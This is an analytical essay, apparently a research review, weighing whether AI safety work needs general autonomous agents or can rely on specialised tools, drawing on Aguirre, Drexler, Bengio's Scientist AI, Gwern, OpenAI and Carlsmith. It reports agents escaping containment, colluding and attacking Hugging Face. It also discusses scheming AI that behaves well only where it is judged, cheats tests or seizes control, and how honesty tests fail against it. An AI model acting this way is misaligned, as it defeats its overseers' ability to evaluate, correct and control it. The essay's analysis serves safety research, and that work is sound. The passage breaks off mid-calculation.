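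The choice of tasks matters even more for time horizons, because a long horizon on checkable software tasks doesn't show that AI can do equally long tasks that depend on judgement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. METR has been trying to close this gap by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and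 colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Task length does not measure required autonomy, even if the length is measured perfectly. Translating a novel takes a person months, but a system could do it just by returning text. Closing a valve when a pipe bursts takes seconds, but whoever does it can't wait for permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use task length as a rough guide to goal complexity, which they treat as a separate dimension from autonomy.

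Researchers have measured time horizons for models that take no actions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes.

AI can also contribute a great deal to long projects without working alone. METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. METR saw signs, however, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

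### A scoring guide

Three grades are enough for sorting tasks, because the evidence rarely supports a finer scale. The cut-offs below are conventions. Verifiability takes the grade of its weakest part, because a cheap, fast test is useless if it is too dangerous to run.

| Property | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Wrong outputs often pass, or nobody knows how often; or the truth takes years to emerge; or the test is unsafe. Example: whether a new treaty will hold | The checker catches most mistakes, but needs hours of expert time or weeks of waiting. Example: whether a drug candidate works in mice | Fewer than about 5% of wrong outputs pass, and the check is cheap, safe and takes minutes. Example: whether a program still crashes on a known input |
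| Breadth | A specialised model does about as well as a general one at equal budget. Example: scoring how unusual a genetic sequence is | Several fields matter, but specialists could do most of the parts separately. Example: writing a safety manual for a laboratory | The fields affect each other throughout. Example: planning a national vaccination campaign |
| Required autonomy | Returning an answer is enough. Example: finding conflicting clauses in two drafts | The work takes a series of actions, but a person can approve the important ones. Example: running a series of laboratory experiments | Waiting for approval would ruin the work. Example: stopping a network attack that spreads in seconds |

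Highly verifiable tasks are easier to give to any AI system. Specialised models are less suited to broad tasks, and systems that only return answers are less suited to tasks that require a lot of autonomy.

Raters will disagree even with a guide like this. The nine ZGCM contributors worked on the same project and used written criteria for every level of every task. On acquiring data, six chose level 4, two chose level 2 and one chose level 1. The team settled on level 3, which none of them had chosen. They agreed more closely on running and monitoring experiments, where seven chose level 4, one level 3 and one level 5.

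The contributors may have disagreed partly because they had different parts of a task in mind. Acquiring data, for example, includes both downloading files from a known source and deciding which new sources to use. Splitting the task and rating each part would address this. But one contributor rated four different tasks lower than anyone else did, which suggests that they applied a stricter standard or had worse experiences with the agents. Clearer definitions would help if the cause was a stricter standard, but not if it was worse experiences.

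When raters differ, the full range of their grades is more informative than the average. The levels only rank tasks, so the step from 1 to 2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4. An average would also hide the difference between a task that everyone rates "medium" and one that half rate "low" and half rate "high". When raters are split like this, it would be better to find out what they disagree about before deciding what kind of system could do the task.

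## The case that specialised tools can do most of the work

If most safety work is narrow and checkable and requires little autonomy, specialised tools could do it, and nobody would need to build a general agent for it. Aguirre makes the fullest case for this in "Engineering the future", the chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He starts with a diagram of three overlapping circles for autonomy, generality and intelligence.

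Systems in only one circle worry him least. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo. Systems in two circles are more useful but riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort. He would forbid only systems in all three. His "Tool AI" therefore includes more than specialised systems, since a very intelligent general model that only answers questions would also qualify. He claims such tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants".

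In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. But such an oracle would be little help with much safety work, because that work involves deciding what to do, such as which flaws to fix first.

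### Danger within a single field

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a malicious expert could develop a new bioweapon with a model that is good only at biology. Large cyberattacks don't require AGI either. The article predicts that if AI progress stays uneven, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else.

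Aguirre largely agrees, comparing a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. The chainsaw isn't safe, but it isn't inherently unsafe. He would restrict the public release of powerful models, much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology, because people who can modify a model can probably remove its safeguards. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars*, which also argues for tool AI, proposes safety standards that get stricter as a tool's potential for harm increases, just as standards are stricter for fentanyl than for hammers.

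Transformer accepts that some risks, such as losing control of AI, depend on AGI. Keeping a system narrow therefore replaces much of the problem of controlling the system with that of controlling its users, which governments have more practice at. But Aguirre expects any AI capability to spread eventually and says society's defences aren't ready, so the defensive work would have to be finished before dangerous tools became common. Some defensive tools are themselves dangerous, since a program that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

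### Broad systems built from limited parts

Some safety work is too broad for any narrow model. For this work, Aguirre proposes combining several AI components with ordinary software in a way that lets people follow what each part is doing. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the combined system would be both general and highly capable. He accepts that this may take more engineering than training one huge network, but argues that limits on computing power would make it the more practical choice.

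He credits this idea partly to Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls his version "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). AI research and development consists of tasks, and as AI automates more of them, it speeds up the development of further AI. Eventually, someone who needs a new capability could ask development services to build a service that provides it. The generality would lie in this ability to produce services, so no single system would have to do everything. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role of "general" in AGI. Agents would be among the products of the development process, but they wouldn't run it.

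Drexler limits each service's job and resources, but not necessarily its knowledge. In his example, a translator benefits from knowing a great deal about the world, but its only job is to return a text. A Drexler service can therefore be a specialised system with a general model inside. When he revisited the report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had developed very differently from what he expected. This is less helpful to someone who wants every component to be narrow, since one language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

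The main safety objection is that a collection of limited parts could behave like a general agent. Suppose the public-health laboratory from the earlier example connects Alder's scoring model to a model that forecasts how a virus will spread, another that designs tests, and a program that orders materials. The combination is a tool as long as a virologist approves each order, but it becomes an agent if the laboratory drops the approvals to save time during an outbreak, even though none of the models has changed.

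Drexler acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour need further study, and that AI services could help people build dangerous AGI agents. But he argues that a system of many services isn't equivalent to one agent pursuing one goal, even if each service is rational. Developers can make services compete and check each other's work, and he thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Bengio and colleagues, however, warn that even narrow agents might collude.

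Recent incidents give some support to the warning. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The incidents show that agents can coordinate without developers designing them to, but these systems could already take actions, so the incidents don't show that components that only answer questions would collude.

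As a safeguard, Aguirre would keep key decisions with people and require a guarantee for any autonomy that remains. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. For a composite system, that probability would have to include failures in the connections between the parts as well as in the parts themselves.

### Broad knowledge without goals

Another approach is to build a general AI that is not an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of superintelligent AI. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that an AGI agent would be dangerous but thought there was no need to build one. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It plans routes much better than he can, but it has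 no "utility" to maximise, and it only shows the route while the user does the driving.

A tool AGI would score the options and display its conclusions, as a route planner does. Karnofsky distinguished this from a hostile AI locked in a box, because a tool would have no motivations to contain. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools tend to become agents. Another problem is how to build a tool AGI. A route planner has no goals of its own because programmers wrote it to search a map, but a large network trained on human text might acquire goals that nobody intended.

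Scientist AI is an attempt to solve that problem. Bengio and colleagues (2025) divided agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposed limiting the first two while increasing the third. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in more detail.

First, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a manufacturer's web page contains the sentence "this drug is safe", the software records that the manufacturer wrote those words. "The drug is safe" becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true. The predictor can then learn from people's lies and ambitions by explaining them instead of imitating them.

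Second, training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign, given its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, to avoid teaching it to steer events. The paper calls this "consequence invariance".

Third, separate code decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm, H, would be with and without the release, and withholds the answer if:

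logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

Here logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold set in advance. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the difference in logits is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer and a threshold of 3 would allow it. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which would be wrong for a correct warning of an outbreak. The paper says such cases need separate analysis.

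The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. Neither value is known. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem follows by simple algebra once C is assumed to exist, so the safety case depends almost entirely on these two arguments.

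The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting. A composite system might involve the last two, so anyone who used Scientist AI as a component would need a further safety case. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the system would suffer the same alignment failures as agents and that the method has practical and theoretical flaws.

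Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure. But in November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the software that rewrites the training data, but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions, so its own plans may go beyond a system that only predicts.

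| Proposal | What it limits | What can remain high |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's Tool AI | At least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence | The other two, with stronger safeguards |
| Drexler's services | The job and resources of each service | Each service's knowledge and intelligence; the generality of the whole |
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Autonomy | Generality and intelligence |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | Autonomy, by restricting both goals and actions | Generality and intelligence |

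### The steps of the argument

The argument that specialised tools are enough starts with existing experts. Aguirre writes that we "don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" because millions of people could do more with better tools. This assumes that each field has enough experts and that tools can take over the work that slows them down.

That is plausible for medicine, but less so for alignment. Tegmark, whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, says that controlling AGI has proved harder than many researchers expected and that no solution is in sight. Tools can't speed up a method that nobody has found. Aguirre has a good reply, which is that people who don't build AGI don't urgently need to know how to align it. The ban in his plan therefore removes a danger and also postpones some of the hardest work.

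Much of the remaining work is also checkable. Aguirre proposes a US government "Apollo project" that would build security mechanisms into AI chips, to help control who can run powerful AI. The project would also develop formal verification, for example to prove that a system has a working off-switch. AI tools would rewrite existing software into forms that engineers can prove secure. These tasks suit almost any kind of AI, because proofs are easy to check.

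This step assumes that people can state precisely what they want to prove. They may be able to do this for an off-switch, but "causes no serious harm" is much harder to specify. Bengio and colleagues say a definition of harm that held up under optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Program length is another obstacle. Aguirre says engineers can currently prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he is relying on AI-powered proof software to extend this to complex ones.

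For work that is both broad and hard to check, the argument relies on composite systems, and therefore on people being able to divide the work into parts and recombine the results. Drexler argues that even high-level engineering design breaks down into distinct tasks that don't need an agent. But a treaty negotiation may lack the clear interfaces that engineering has between components.

The last step is that waiting costs less than failure. Let D be the cost of delay, L the loss from a catastrophe, and r the amount by which waiting reduces its probability. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

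D < r × L

Aguirre accepts that D includes slower cures for disease, but gives reasons to think it is modest. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Many narrow systems would also fit easily under a cap on computing power, since AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. But L could include everyone alive. Tegmark thinks beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

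The weak point is r, because waiting reduces the risk only if others wait too. Aguirre would enforce the delay with caps on computing power, which he considers feasible because only a few companies make specialised AI chips. Tegmark argues that the US and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, since neither would gain from being first to build something uncontrollable. But a government that expects to control its AGI has no such reason to stop. If it carries on, r shrinks for everyone else while D stays the same. The case for waiting then depends on how well the tools can protect against an AGI that someone else builds.

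## The case that the decisive tasks need general, capable agents

Aguirre's plan fails if only a general agent can do some task on which everything else depends. People usually suggest that solving alignment is such a task, and they give three separate reasons. The first is that hard research is too broad for specialised systems, which is a reason to want general ones. The second is that systems that can act learn more than systems that can't, which is a reason to want agents. The third is that developers who hold back lose to those who don't, which is a reason to take people out of the process.

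### Breadth

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the breadth argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern reproduces. He argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for all of them. Even if someone could, some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the project was finished. Software that could learn new tasks, and discover which ones need doing, would be far more useful, but he thought it would need general intelligence.

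Safety work involves far fewer tasks than a whole economy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues listed 105 areas of research. Building software for all of them would be a lot of work but not impossible, and Drexler expects AI to help build each new service as people need it. The harder part is discovering what needs doing, because research can join fields in ways that nobody foresaw. When Einstein started working on gravity in 1907, he didn't know he would need the geometry of curved spaces. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912. Specialised tools designed in 1907 for research on gravity would probably have left out that geometry.

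But Einstein only needed to notice what kind of mathematics he was missing and have someone to ask. A researcher with narrow tools and knowledgeable colleagues might manage the same way, although more slowly than a system that already knew both fields.

General models have overtaken more specialised ones in several domains, which gives the argument some support. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 with carefully designed prompts scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language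 within the contest's time limit.

Neither example compares specialised and general models built on equal budgets. Companies had spent enormous sums on the general models, Med-PaLM 2 was itself an adapted general model, and the winning version of Gemini had extra training in mathematics. A specialised model can still beat a general one of similar size, as ZGCM-1 did at searching compiled programs. A general model can also call a specialised one, so a laboratory may want both.

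The breadth argument shows at most that the work needs broad knowledge, which a general model that only answers questions could supply. The argument therefore counts against relying on narrow models alone, but not against Bengio's Scientist AI.

### Action

Gwern argues that systems which choose their own actions will be better than tools even at purely intellectual work. His short proof is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving its answer, so it will do as well as the tool when actions don't help and better when they do.

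The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so a real agent with limited resources could do worse. The proof doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is, and Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept it and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

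His evidence for a large advantage comes mostly from machine learning. One example is active learning, in which a system chooses the data it learns from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical starts to kill cells, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows whether one dose is lethal. To find the threshold to within ε, the number of tests needed is roughly:

- 1/ε if the laboratory picks doses at random
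- log₂(1/ε) if each new dose splits the remaining range in half

For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 tests compared with 10. Few real problems divide so neatly, but choosing each experiment based on the result of the last one often saves a lot of work.

AlphaGo is a second example. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that weren't in the records. Gwern adds that a Go program trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no person would play them. Similarly, a tool exposed only to normal use may be dangerous because nobody knows what it will do in an abnormal situation.

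These examples support less than the essay's title suggests, because Gwern defines actions broadly enough to include concentrating computation on part of an input, choosing training examples, adjusting the speed of learning, and running experiments in the outside world. Almost every language model already does the first of these, and it gives the model no access to anything. AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board and remained a very narrow system. In the dose example, choosing tests carefully makes human control easier, because a person has to approve 10 tests instead of 1,000. The case for giving a system real freedom to act is stronger when useful experiments are quick and numerous, as they are in software.

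If Gwern is right, Scientist AI will learn less than an agent that cost the same, because Bengio and colleagues never reward their predictor for what happens after it answers. Gwern also doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, has no goal. He assumes that Google tests changes on users and keeps those that increase use and revenue. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and their phones send Google data on the result. On this view, the program and the company together behave like an agent, even though a person does the driving.

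### Competition

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people want results more than advice; someone who asks for directions, for example, usually wants to arrive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that AI companies build agents because their customers want them. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intended this.

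People also slow things down. If human work takes up a share h of the time a process needs, then making everything else instantaneous can speed up the process by at most:

1/h

This is a form of Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, applied similar arithmetic to alignment research in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that getting a lot of work out of the system would mean automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If all tasks take equally long, automating 90% of them allows at most a tenfold gain, 99% a hundredfold gain, and 99.9% a thousandfold gain.

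Human supervisors may also stop being useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Under Amdahl's law, though, the slow step that limits a process isn't always human approval. If a vaccine trial takes a year, removing a virologist who spends an afternoon reviewing the design saves almost no time. The competition argument is also about what companies and armies will choose to build, not what a task requires. A law that bound everyone could change that choice. Gwern expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the spread of agents, but not to remove the competitive pressure.

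OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains evidence on both sides. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, despite having strong competitors. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the training runs OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Restricting one kind of AI may therefore move work elsewhere without reducing it much.

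### Building a researcher to align its successors

People who believe that alignment needs very capable AI disagree about whether to build it, though AI companies mostly want to. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* traces the idea to a March 2022 post in which Leike proposed a minimum viable product for alignment, an AI system just good enough to help align better ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research* sets the required capability at the level of top human experts. An AI at that level could do alignment research at least as well as people alone, and much faster.

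In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues set out OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster than people. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought building such a system was the best way to look for one. They believed that evaluating alignment research was much easier than producing it, so they expected human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work.

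That plan said that "narrower" systems with human-level skills in the relevant domains would be enough, and that they would be easier to align. But it proposed using language models, which it described as useful because they already know a lot about human values. These systems were narrower than a superintelligence, but not narrow in the way AlphaFold is. The plan also noted that language models weren't independent agents by default and wouldn't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research.

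OpenAI's plans now rely on agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the company aimed to complete a "fully autonomous" researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI kept the date but described an AI researcher that would work under human supervision. It said the same system could do alignment research and build defences against dangerous AI. According to Fortune (2026), the system would be able to set its own research questions.

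By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for each workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what they wrote, and more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These figures show that agents are useful to researchers who direct them, but they are little evidence of whether agents could take over the directing, which is what Leike's arithmetic shows to be so valuable.

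OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that safety may not keep pace. In 2022, Leike noted that much of the daily work of alignment research is ordinary machine learning, so a system that could do it might speed up AI progress even more. He argued that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway.

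### Refusing to build it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known source of the opposite conclusion. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of MIRI's president, Soares, and its co-founder Yudkowsky, argues that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. It also argues that developers couldn't train a narrow system for alignment alone, because they have no known solutions to train it on and no way to check its proposals.

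In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Rogero (2025) examines whether there is a "sweet spot" where an AI is capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to be dangerous. He thinks an AI that could make real progress on alignment would have to understand how a mind reconciles conflicting aims, and would then probably notice that its own aims differed from its developers'. He also doubts that companies could hit a sweet spot with current methods, even if one existed, or that they would stop there when they could build something more capable.

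Ryan Greenblatt, whose proposals the post criticises, replied in the comments. He doesn't think misaligned goals are inevitable at that level, and he expects a system only just capable enough to take over safety research to be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one. He agrees that an AI trusted with all safety research could seize control if it were misaligned, but he says weaker AI might do a lot of useful work under safeguards before then, which could help people align the system that takes over the research.

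The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. Rogero believes that partial alignment does almost nothing to make a powerful AI safer, so even many small results could leave the danger unchanged. Greenblatt only wants the next system to pursue its developers' intentions reliably enough for them to hand the research over to it. Rogero's argument is convincing for an AI that must solve the whole problem alone, but much less so for subtasks such as finding a bug in an experiment. But help with subtasks won't be enough if the whole problem depends on one insight that no human can reach. OpenAI conceded in its 2022 plan that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous, so the two camps disagree more about how likely this is than about whether it is possible.

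On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making people smarter instead, and acknowledge that AI focused on biotechnology might help. They warn that this can't work during a race, because even the enhanced researchers might need decades. Rogero says he might accept narrow AI for this purpose if a treaty could permit it without leaving large loopholes. People would still do the alignment research under this plan, with specialised models doing some of the biology.

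*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) objects that this route would in effect create a successor species, which might be even harder to align than AI. But the objection concerns embryo selection that might raise IQs to 300 or more, while the website calls for researchers who are a step or two beyond Einstein but whose brains and emotions would otherwise be like everyone else's.

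Others doubt that any single researcher, human or AI, could solve AI safety. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that an "AI scientist" won't do it, and counts misuse and social upheaval as part of the problem, along with misaligned systems. It points out that people still haven't worked out how to get along after thousands of years of experience with human intelligence.

### What each argument predicts

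The arguments have different consequences for software, biology and alignment research.

| Argument | Software | Biology | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | General models find flaws that specialised ones miss, especially where several programs interact | Specialised models hold their own within one science but can't plan a response to an outbreak | Specialised models help with defined experiments but not with choosing an approach |
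| Action | Systems that run programs and choose the next test beat systems that only read code | Systems that choose each experiment need fewer of them | Agents that run their own experiments beat systems that only suggest them |
| Competition | Defenders who wait for approval fall behind attackers who don't | Removing people gains little where experiments and trials set the pace | Teams that use agents pull ahead, but so do teams making AI more capable |
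| Dangerous competence | None; useful work may be possible at safe levels | None; narrow models may be useful and controllable | AI helps with small problems but not the central ones until it is dangerous |

The breadth argument would be weaker if a specialised model matched a general one, at equal budget, on a task that combines several fields. The action argument would be weaker if a system that only gave advice did as well as an agent with the same model and budget. Comparing teams that require human approval with teams that don't would help test the competition argument.

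The claim about dangerous competence is the hardest to test. If today's AI fails to solve alignment, that fits both Rogero's view and the view that slightly better AI would succeed. The clearest evidence against him would be verifiable progress on a central problem that had defeated leading researchers, made by an AI that people could reliably control.

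## The case for automating checkable work first, and the objection that the rest decides safety

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes an order for automating this research. Researchers would start with the work they can check through experiments or formal methods such as proofs, and use AI to do a huge amount of it. Much of that work would aim to make them better at judging the research they can't check in these ways.

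His goal is a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be such a researcher. Once it was built, people could still review its work and step in when they saw a problem.

For much of the essay, Carlsmith assumes that the AI isn't scheming, meaning it isn't secretly working against its developers. Such an AI could still tailor its work to its reviewers' opinions, cheat on a software test, or produce research that nobody knows how to assess. Developers can correct these failures only if they can tell good work from bad.

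### How people evaluate research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a clear metric improves. Developers of more capable AI have many of these metrics, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Alignment researchers have some too, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.

In "normal science", people ask less clear-cut questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists still agree on a lot, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and reliable ways of checking mathematics. He puts much of alignment research in this group. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Anyone who doubts an explanation of this result can test it by making a prediction and running another experiment. Carlsmith thinks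 alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can inspect and alter any part of a model and run experiments at computer speed.

In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question by the time someone needs the answer, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy and predicting the distant future. In alignment, it includes deciding which threats to prepare for and whether an overall strategy makes sense. He thinks people have a weak record of judging such work, because they keep disagreeing about it.

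The grouping depends on how people can test an idea, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because it made predictions that others could check. Work can also move from one group to another. Researchers could once only argue about whether an AI might deceive its trainers, but they can now study some forms of this in real models.

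These groups sort the work by verifiability, but not by breadth or required autonomy. Carlsmith suggests that some alignment research may not need an AI with long-term goals, since a system could do limited tasks with short-term goals. One reader objected that the research also includes fitting all the pieces into a coherent plan. Carlsmith replied that little in his argument depends on using systems without long-term goals, and that an AI could assess a long-term plan in five minutes without wanting it to succeed.

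### Judging the output and judging the process

A reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by trying to follow its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. They can also consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused evaluation.

Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but also because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee deliberately hid. The review may still be good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee.

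Process-focused evaluation could help people trust work they can't check directly. Suppose researchers can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, that is some evidence that an AI trained on both levels would do well on level 3. Interpretability could add evidence by showing whether the AI was trying to answer correctly.

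A scheming AI could spoil this test by behaving well only at the levels that people can judge. Researchers would then have to rely on checking each output, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting useful experiments than useful conceptual work from such an AI. He considers using a schemer at all very dangerous, and thinks researchers should first look for another plan.

### Using experiments to automate conceptual work

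Once AI can do empirical alignment research, developers could run many copies to study evaluation. The copies could investigate how training on one kind of task affects behaviour on another, improve interpretability tools, and test scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Carlsmith expects the results to make conceptual research easier to automate.

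This would be circular if building the AI researcher already required a lot of conceptual research. Carlsmith compares building it to automating physics, which might not require the developers to make new discoveries in physics. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will need conceptual advances that nobody can immediately test, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the AI researcher won't need major ones. He accepts that someone must combine the experimental results into a judgement about whether the AI researcher is safe, and that this is partly conceptual work.

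He is also somewhat reassured that companies want AI to do biology, product design and other work that is hard to evaluate. They will probably spend heavily on better evaluation as a result, and alignment researchers could use what they develop. But the improvements might come too late, or only with AI so powerful that it is more likely to scheme.

A reader doubted that profit would solve the problem at all, because an investor who promised an AI a reward for making $1 billion could judge its plans mainly by the bank balance. This is a good objection, since companies that can wait for results have less reason to pay for the better evaluation that alignment needs.

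### The judgement before each release

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, then all at UK AISI, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this kind of plan could fail even if no AI is scheming at the start. They describe a series of AI agents, each of which helps research the safety of the next. If the next agent seems safe, its developers release it, and it joins the research on its successor.

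Each round ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The developers can go ahead only if the estimated risk is low and the estimate is well calibrated, meaning that if they gave 100 agents a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 should be safe.

The paper distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people find it difficult to define exactly what a bus looks like but are very good at telling whether a photograph contains one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones where human judgement is also systematically wrong.

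Bowkis and colleagues find such tasks throughout alignment research, including in Carlsmith's normal science. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for and what each result means, so its task is less crisp than it may seem. Researchers also can't directly measure how an advanced AI would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how relevant it is.

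This judgement can produce what the paper calls an output-level failure, in which an individual piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct within its stated uncertainty, but someone combines them incorrectly.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

As an example of an aggregation-level failure, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

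Suppose that before testing a new agent, developers think it is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report a different honesty test, and the agent passes all ten. All ten papers rely on the assumption that a model has a stable character, so a schemer will often give itself away in conversation. If the assumption is true, a safe agent has a 90% chance of passing each test and a schemer has a 30% chance. If it is false, a schemer can fake honesty and also has a 90% chance. The researchers correctly put the chance that the assumption is false at 10%.

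For any one test, a schemer's chance of passing is:

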